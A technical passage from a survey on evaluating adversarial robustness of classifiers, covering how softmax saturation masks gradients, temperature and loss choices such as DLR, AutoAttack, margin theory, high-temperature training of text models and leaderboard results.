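The last network looked more robust than most adversarially trained ones, but one temperature change removed nearly all of its robust accuracy. Tuning PGD's step size could not do this on the binary networks, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero at any step size.

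These networks became overconfident unintentionally. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute the missing gradients to the quantised weights, which can't shrink to the small values found in ordinary networks. The logits of the ResNet-18 with binary weights were about four times as sensitive to changes in the image as those of an ordinary ResNet-18, as measured by the average singular value of the Jacobian. Quantisation doesn't always have this effect. In their ImageNet experiments, where the first and last layers kept full precision and extra scaling factors adjusted the layers, ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely.

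They suggest two ways to choose the temperature. One is to scale the logits until the average singular value of the Jacobian is 1, and then check that the softmax isn't saturated. Suppose there are $d$ classes and γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. The confidence is certain to stay below 1 − ρ if

$$\frac{1}{T} < \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

Gupta and Ajanthan set ρ to 0.01. With ten classes, this makes the logarithm 6.79, so a gap of 100 requires a temperature above 14.7. The other method tries 100 scales for each image and keeps the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image. Both methods worked almost equally well on CIFAR-10.

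A temperature that is too high weakens the attack because it pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ordinary weights kept 48.73 per cent accuracy under PGD. When Gupta and Ajanthan divided the logits by 10, accuracy rose to 61.27 per cent, whereas their Jacobian method reduced it to 47.17 per cent. Testing with a single arbitrary temperature can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

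The whole curve is more informative. If the robustness is real, the lowest score should be close to the score at temperature 1, as it was for this adversarially trained network. If saturation only made the network look robust, the score should fall sharply as the temperature rises. The evaluator should count a picture as robust only if the attack fails at every temperature.

### Losses that saturation can't flatten

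The evaluator can use the logit-margin loss instead of adjusting the temperature. This loss is the negative of the logit margin and involves no softmax. Multiplying all the logits by 20 leaves the signs of the loss's gradient unchanged, so PGD takes the same steps.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein's paper, points out that an extreme rescaling could still, in principle, mask the gradient of the margin loss. Their DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, avoids this:

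$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the picture is correctly classified and becomes positive when another class wins. The cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1 shows how the three losses respond when all logits grow by a factor of 20:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit-margin loss | DLR |
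|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.170 | −2 | −2/3 |
| 80, 40, 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, computed as 0 | −40 | −2/3 |

The factor of 20 cancels in DLR and in its gradient.

The denominator also steers the attack towards pictures in which the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. It requires at least three classes, so for a two-class problem such as film reviews or ballots, the evaluator can use the logit margin instead.

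Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published networks, most of them adversarially trained. With their automatic version of PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00 per cent for cross-entropy, 49.46 for the logit margin and 48.53 for DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests on the ResNet-18 with quantised activations, however, PGD with DLR left 4.57 per cent accuracy, while cross-entropy at an adjusted temperature left almost none.

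### AutoAttack

Because any single loss can fail, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. APGD begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best picture so far.
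2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. It also tries nine targets.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per picture.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

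The differences between the four scores also help to diagnose a failure. For five of the CIFAR-10 networks, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Defence | Unaltered | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Inventors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
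| Alternative to softmax cross-entropy (Pang and colleagues) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.50 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three white-box attacks agree to within half a point and the black-box attack succeeds less often, as expected when the gradient is usable. On the next two networks, the cross-entropy attack is the outlier, as it would be under saturation.

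Networks that give unreliable cross-entropy scores can differ greatly in robustness. The neural-level-sets network keeps about 40 per cent accuracy under every attack that works, close to the figure originally reported, while Pang and colleagues' network keeps none. An evaluator who gets an unreliable score therefore needs another attack to find out how robust the network is.

The k-winners-take-all network has a discontinuous output, so its gradients are unreliable for every loss, and Square Attack, which uses random search, does best. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the network's accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0 per cent. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50 per cent was still far too high. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

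### When the logit margin misleads

A loss built on logits can have a strong gradient that points the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a two-class classifier that has a single input value. The gradient of the logit-margin loss has two parts, one that raises the wrong class's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one.

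If increasing the input by one unit lowers the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1, the margin loss rises by 2, so the attacker increases the input. But if the true logit soon stops falling, the wrong logit never overtakes it in that direction. An attacker who followed only the wrong logit would have decreased the input instead, which might have raised that logit enough to change the prediction.

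To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the brightness values for which the two parts disagree and split them into two groups by which part is larger. They add up the absolute slopes of the margin loss within each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means the parts are balanced. The ratio describes only the starting point and can change during the attack, so they warn against using it to rank defences.

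Their Margin Decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps on only one part of the loss, switching to the other part at the next restart, and its remaining 80 steps on the full margin. The table compares it with other attacks on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Logit margin | APGD, DLR | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
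|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.32 | 51.49 | 51.22 | 44.70 | 44.45 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature Scatter | 69.35 | 69.56 | 51.82 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 34.19 |

For the last three networks, cross-entropy and the logit margin give almost identical scores, and both are more than 25 points too high. An evaluator who replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin would detect a saturated softmax, but here the matching scores would be falsely reassuring. On the standard network, the logit margin does worse than cross-entropy.

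Ma and colleagues found such problems in 6 of 17 defences and identified label smoothing as a major cause. Label smoothing trains a network towards less than full confidence in the true class and equal probabilities for the other classes. When they added it to ordinary training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0 to 10.86 per cent, but Margin Decomposition still reduced accuracy to zero. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32 to 51.15 per cent, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition was almost unchanged at 44.54 per cent. Low confidence therefore does not guarantee an informative gradient.

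They also write that checks for obfuscated gradients can't detect this problem, but that claim is too strong. In Croce and Hein's tests on the adversarial-interpolation network, the black-box Square Attack beat the white-box APGD with cross-entropy, leaving 66.88 per cent accuracy compared with 71.40 per cent.

Targeting each wrong class separately avoids most of the difficulty. On the same network, untargeted DLR left accuracy at 52.87 per cent, while targeted DLR reduced it to 37.53 per cent. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's parts with their own attacks, the result changed by at most 0.4 points on any network. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a small source of error for an evaluator who already runs AutoAttack in full.

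### Fitting the attack to the classifier

AutoAttack assumes a fairly conventional network. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) show how an evaluator can proceed when that assumption fails. They study a model that sees each training example only once and predicts the class of whichever stored category best matches the input. Choosing the best match has no useful gradient, so for the attack they replaced it with a softmax over the categories' scores. They fooled undefended models on 89 to 100 per cent of the pictures across four data sets.

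Cairns and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences can depend on the test. Adversarial training on pictures made with an earlier version of the model looked strong under transfer attacks but collapsed when they attacked the final model directly. They therefore recommend testing the deployed model with attacks made for it.

An evaluation of high-confidence training has to test every adversarial example on the deployed classifier, but the attacker can compute gradients at a different temperature. Yang and colleagues tested super-fitting, and Xuan and colleagues tested high-temperature training. Both groups attacked the right models, but they relied largely on a loss that the training had flattened.

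Athalye and colleagues add that an evaluator shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another but succeeds equally often, the networks are equally robust. They also write that the last adaptive attack, like a final measurement on test data, has to come after all changes to the defence.

### A checklist

1. Fix the classifier, the budget and the attacker's knowledge before testing.
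2. Count the correctly classified pictures whose gradient is exactly zero, at the precision the attack uses.
3. Run PGD with cross-entropy at temperatures from 1 to at least 1,000, and test the results on the original classifier.
4. Repeat the attack with the logit margin and, if there are enough classes, with DLR. Target every wrong class in turn, or the highest-scoring ones if there are too many.
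5. Run all of AutoAttack and investigate any large gap between its parts.
6. Add an attack that doesn't use the classifier's gradient, such as HopSkipJumpAttack or high-confidence examples from another network.
7. Enlarge the budget until accuracy reaches zero, with and without a random start. At the original budget, add steps and restarts until the score stops falling.
8. Count a picture as robust only if every attack within the budget failed on it. If the defence changes, start again.

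## Can training for confidence also produce real robustness?

Training for confidence can produce real robustness if it makes the logit margin grow faster than the margin's sensitivity to the input. The clearest published gain comes from text classifiers trained at a high temperature, which kept about ten points of extra robust accuracy after calibration. Very long training produced a modest gain on images of handwritten digits. Other theory and experiments suggest that increasing the margin often does not move the decision boundary, and that the most robust image classifiers are less confident than ordinary ones.

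### Margin divided by sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its value can change as the input moves. If the logit margin has Lipschitz constant β, moving a picture by a distance r lowers its margin by at most βr. The prediction stays correct as long as the margin is positive, so the distance from a picture $x$ to its nearest adversarial example is at least

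$$R(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{\beta}$$

where $m(x)$ is the picture's margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use a bound of this kind to connect margins with robustness.

A picture with a margin of 3 and a constant of 6 is safe within a distance of 0.5. If training multiplies all the logits by 20, the margin becomes 60 and the constant 120, so the safe distance is still 0.5. With two classes, the confidence rises from 0.953 to a number that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. If the margin had risen to 60 while the constant only doubled to 12, the safe distance would be 5.

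The constant β depends on how distance is measured. For Euclidean distance, β is the greatest Euclidean length of the margin's gradient anywhere in the region. For a budget on the largest change to any brightness value, it is the greatest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Because β is the steepness at the steepest point in the region, the bound holds even where the network is nonlinear. The real distance to the boundary can be much larger than the bound, since the margin may never fall that fast along the way.

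It also matters that β measures the margin and not the loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that networks with larger loss gradients were more vulnerable to attack. On a saturated network, the loss gradient can be zero while the margin's slopes are steep, so by that measure the network would appear perfectly robust. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may not explain networks with masked gradients.

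Their theory also suggests that a given margin protects large pictures less. They proved that in untrained networks the sum of the absolute slopes grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of architecture. A picture with four times as many values therefore needs about twice the margin to withstand the same change to each value. In their experiments, this dependence on size persisted after training but faded when they penalised large gradients more heavily.

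### Networks that can't inflate their logits

One way to stop a network from enlarging its margins by rescaling alone is to limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these limits is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If the list of logits has a constant of 1 for Euclidean distance, the difference between any two logits has a constant of at most √2. A margin of 0.71 then guarantees a safe distance of 0.5, and doubling the margin doubles the guaranteed distance.

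In such a network, training for larger margins pushes the guaranteed boundary outwards, at least around the training images. Gradient masking can't inflate the result, because the guarantee is calculated and doesn't depend on an attack failing.

But the guarantee doesn't require high confidence. With two classes, a margin of 0.71 gives a confidence of only 0.67 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.05, the same network has a confidence of 0.9999993 and the same safe distance.

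The layer limits have to be tight for the guarantee to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the constant is 1,024, and the guaranteed distance is less than 0.06 even with a margin of 60. Tight limits also restrict which functions the network can learn. Lyu and Li suggest combining such limits with very long training, but they didn't test this.

### Very long training

Lyu and Li studied what happens when training continues after a network has classified every training example correctly. Their theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. For many standard networks without bias terms, $L$ is the number of layers. To discount margins that come only from larger weights, they define the normalised margin:

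$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n m(x_n)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{L}}$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights and $m(x_n)$ is the margin of training example $n$. They proved that a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases once the training loss is low enough, so continued training does more than make the logits larger.

The process is slow at an ordinary learning rate. According to their theory, the logits grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the margin. Lyu and Li sped this up by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. They saved a small MNIST network at five points during training:

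| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3 |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3 |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3 |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1 |

A loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² implies logit margins of about 2,000 or more on the training images. PGD with cross-entropy would compute a gradient of zero on those images, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Lyu and Li had to rewrite the loss computation to keep training the network.

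They tested robustness with Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, which works on the logits and so isn't affected by saturation. Robust accuracy rose noticeably from the first network to the fourth, on both training and test images. The fifth was clearly better than the first, but at some distances no better than the fourth. On test images, all five networks performed almost identically at distances below about 0.2.

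The attack could still have been worse at finding small adversarial changes on networks with huge logits, because it has to balance the logit term against the size of the change. Lyu and Li varied its learning rate and the number of steps used to find that balance, and the curves kept their shape and relative positions. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, though testing a second kind of attack would have strengthened the case. Normalised margins rose on CIFAR-10 as well, but Lyu and Li tested robustness only on digits.

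The normalised margin grew about 21-fold over the five networks, but robustness did not increase in proportion. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant was changing too. Dividing by the size of the weights removes the effect of rescaling, but a different arrangement of weights with the same total size can still make the network more sensitive.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, by contrast, that training beyond the point where the loss reached its minimum could improve test accuracy, but it "severely damages the network's robustness". The last few points of accuracy came with considerably larger gradients. Gradient sizes also differed greatly between training and test pictures, which is a problem for any argument based on training margins. Lyu and Li's theorem covers only the training examples, while an attacker chooses new ones.

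### Large margins with a nearby boundary

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that maximising the margin can lead to a vulnerable network even when a robust one exists. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate two classes with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Each input has $d$ values and Euclidean length √d, and any two training examples are nearly at right angles.

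A robust network for these examples is easy to construct by giving each training example its own neuron, which outputs 1 for that example and 0 for the others. Changing the prediction for any training example then takes a perturbation whose length is proportional to √d. This is the best possible order of magnitude, since the examples are only about that far apart.

Training doesn't find this network. By Lyu and Li's theorem, training with very small steps approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin per unit of weight. Vardi and colleagues showed that every such solution has the same weakness. Let $y_i$ be +1 or −1 according to the class of training example $x_i$, and let

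$$v = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$$

for a suitable positive number η. Subtracting $v$ from any positive training example makes the network classify it as negative, and adding $v$ to any negative one makes it positive. If the classes are reasonably balanced, the length of $v$ is at most of the order of √(d/m), where $m$ is the number of training examples.

If the examples are almost exactly at right angles to each other and $m$ is proportional to $d$, the length of $v$ doesn't grow with $d$. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55. Ignoring constant factors, the trained network fails at a distance of about 1, while the robust network would withstand about 55.

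The result makes sense because a network needs less weight to reach the same margins when one neuron serves many examples of a class than when every example has its own. But a perturbation along the direction those examples share then affects all of them together. The vector $v$ depends only on the training data, so it fools every network that such training might produce, whatever its width.

The theorem requires fewer training examples than input values, and the examples must be nearly at right angles to each other. CIFAR-10 meets neither condition, since it has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, and photographs are far from being at right angles. A second version of the theorem allows larger data sets if only a limited number of examples have exactly the smallest margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed almost all the labels even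 with many more examples than input values. The theorem rules out the general claim that a larger normalised margin means a more distant boundary, but it doesn't prove that long training must fail on real pictures.

### Training text classifiers at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues wanted to build the effect of extreme confidence into a network's weights, so that an attacker couldn't remove it by changing the temperature afterwards. They trained DeBERTa on film reviews with the logits divided by 200, ran it at temperature 1, and calibrated it before each attack. Compared with training at temperature 1, the accuracies in per cent were:

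| Training temperature | Unaltered | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.56 | 32.40 | 18.79 | 21.36 | 21.11 |
| 200 | 87.55 | 35.83 | 26.83 | 31.49 | 35.18 |

Without calibration, the second network scored 61.01 per cent under PWWS. About a quarter of the apparent 40-point gain therefore remained, while accuracy on unaltered reviews was one point lower.

Raina and colleagues' explanation is that a high training temperature pushes the logits of the two classes further apart, so an attack has to change them more. They confirmed that the logits spread out, but this alone can't explain the gain in robustness, because each replaced word may also change the logits more. They didn't report how much each replacement changed the logits, and they say the gain still needs a rigorous explanation.

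Part of the remaining gain may also be illusory. These scores come from calibration only, without the slower search for the temperature at which the attack works best. They also varied much more between training runs than the scores at temperature 1, with a standard deviation under DeepWordBug of 4.71 points compared with 0.66. This would happen if calibration had restored the attack's search better in some runs than in others, although the networks may also have differed in robustness.

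Raina and colleagues offer a transfer test as further evidence. The high-temperature network had 47.53 per cent accuracy on PWWS texts that fooled the ordinary network, so these texts were less effective than direct attacks. But the DDi-AT network, whose robustness was mostly illusory, scored 50.00 per cent in the same kind of test. Because the two scores are similar, the test can't show that the high-temperature network is robust. Ranking the words by the drop in the logit margin would be more informative.

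The gain also depended on the task. The table gives the temperature with the highest calibrated PWWS score on five data sets, with accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Best temperature | PWWS, temperature 1 | PWWS, best temperature | Unaltered, temperature 1 | Unaltered, best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 200 | 21.36 | 31.49 | 88.56 | 87.55 |
| Emotions in Twitter messages | 200 | 11.85 | 16.28 | 92.72 | 85.67 |
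| Grammatical or not | 10 | 10.23 | 11.98 | 83.70 | 84.21 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 50 | 19.79 | 22.54 | 93.17 | 93.00 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 10 | 28.63 | 32.75 | 87.46 | 88.21 |

Picking the best temperature after seeing the scores overstates the method's benefit, and several of the gains are about as large as the variation between training runs. On the emotion data, the 4-point gain came with a 7-point drop in ordinary accuracy. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, training at temperature 20 lowered accuracy under PWWS from 43.00 to 37.58 per cent. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 96,000 training articles, temperature 10 raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.08 to 50.42 per cent. They could not explain why the two results differed.

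On film reviews, they also combined temperature 200 with four kinds of adversarial training. Accuracy under PWWS was between 29.96 and 31.46 per cent, no better than with the high temperature alone. Doubling the number of epochs lowered the score from 31.49 to 30.11 per cent. Gradient normalisation, which had caused the accidental overconfidence in DDi-AT, was useful here. Without it, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 85.12 per cent, while the calibrated PWWS score hardly changed.

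### Are robust networks confident?

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained image networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were generally less confident, both when they were right and when they were wrong. If high confidence produced robustness, the most robust networks should be among the most confident. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

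The researchers also measured calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, it averaged 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 can't be the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy, because a network that is always fully confident and right 95 per cent of the time has a gap of only 0.05. Their definition can give large gaps extra weight, which may explain the higher figure. Grabinski and colleagues caution that adversarially trained networks aren't always better calibrated on unaltered pictures, although they are consistently less overconfident.

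Low confidence doesn't cause the robustness either. Two of the architectures, one of them hypersphere embedding, gave unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training, but only the adversarially trained versions were robust. A more likely explanation is that adversarial training repeatedly shows the network pictures close to its decision boundary, where it can't reach large margins without making mistakes that incur a high loss.

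Confidence can also rise during adversarial training while robustness on new pictures falls. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test pictures jumps when the learning rate first drops and then declines as training continues. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared the best network from such a run with the last one. The last network assigned nearly all the attacked training pictures to their true classes with high certainty, but it did worse on attacked test pictures. They define a network's adversarial certainty as the variance of its logits, averaged over attacked pictures:

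$$AC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}\big(z(x_n^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Their method first adjusts the weights to lower this quantity, then generates new adversarial examples and trains on them. Adding it to several kinds of adversarial training consistently improved robust accuracy.

The improvement supports their view that overconfidence on attacked training images harms robustness. However, the variance alone can't determine how robust a network is, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 20 makes the variance 400 times larger, but every adversarial example still fools the network. Their theorem, which covers one training step of a linear classifier on artificial data, doesn't separate the effect of lower confidence from that of a stronger attack either. The less certain examples in that model are also more strongly perturbed, so the benefit could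 equally come from training against a stronger attack.

### The best adversarially trained networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and also records any stronger attack that researchers find. Its top CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 from 2024. The network classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first.

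MeanSparse, in second place, uses the same kind of network with an added operation that removes small variations in its internal features. It has the higher score under AutoAttack, at 75.28 per cent, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust network on that basis. RobustBench ranks it lower because APGD reduced its accuracy to 73.10 per cent when the attacker replaced the gradient of the added operation with a smooth approximation. A change that makes the gradient less useful can therefore add about two points of apparent robustness, even near the top of the leaderboard.

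Yang and colleagues' super-fitted network scored higher than all of these, at 78.59 per cent, but the attack used relied mainly on cross-entropy, so the score isn't comparable with an AutoAttack result. Under AutoAttack, Tsilivis and colleagues' overconfident networks all scored below 1 per cent. The 98 adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 53.44 per cent.

### What the extra confidence costs

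Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but training for confidence can too. If a network normally needs 200 epochs, adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about as many gradient computations as 1,600 ordinary epochs. Yang and colleagues trained for confidence for up to 30,000 epochs, though their MUCS loss was much faster. The leading adversarially trained network is a far larger project, trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

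Training for confidence can also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures about as much as adversarial training does. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate on such pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. Yang and colleagues' two super-fitted ResNet-18s were 9 to 10 points below the 93.02 per cent that Bunzel gives for an ordinary ResNet-18. High-temperature training usually causes a much smaller loss, and on CIFAR-100 it even improved accuracy.

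Saturation also makes the classifier's confidence useless to its operator. Raina and colleagues' overconfident film-review classifier had an average confidence of 99.98 per cent. A well-calibrated classifier with that confidence would make about one mistake in 5,000 texts, but this one was wrong about once in nine. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs the confidence to be lower for those cases. Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence was more useful in adversarially trained networks, where it helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, though not under kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

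The model's owner can often fix its calibration by adjusting the temperature. This preserves any real robustness, but saturation no longer hinders gradient-based attacks.
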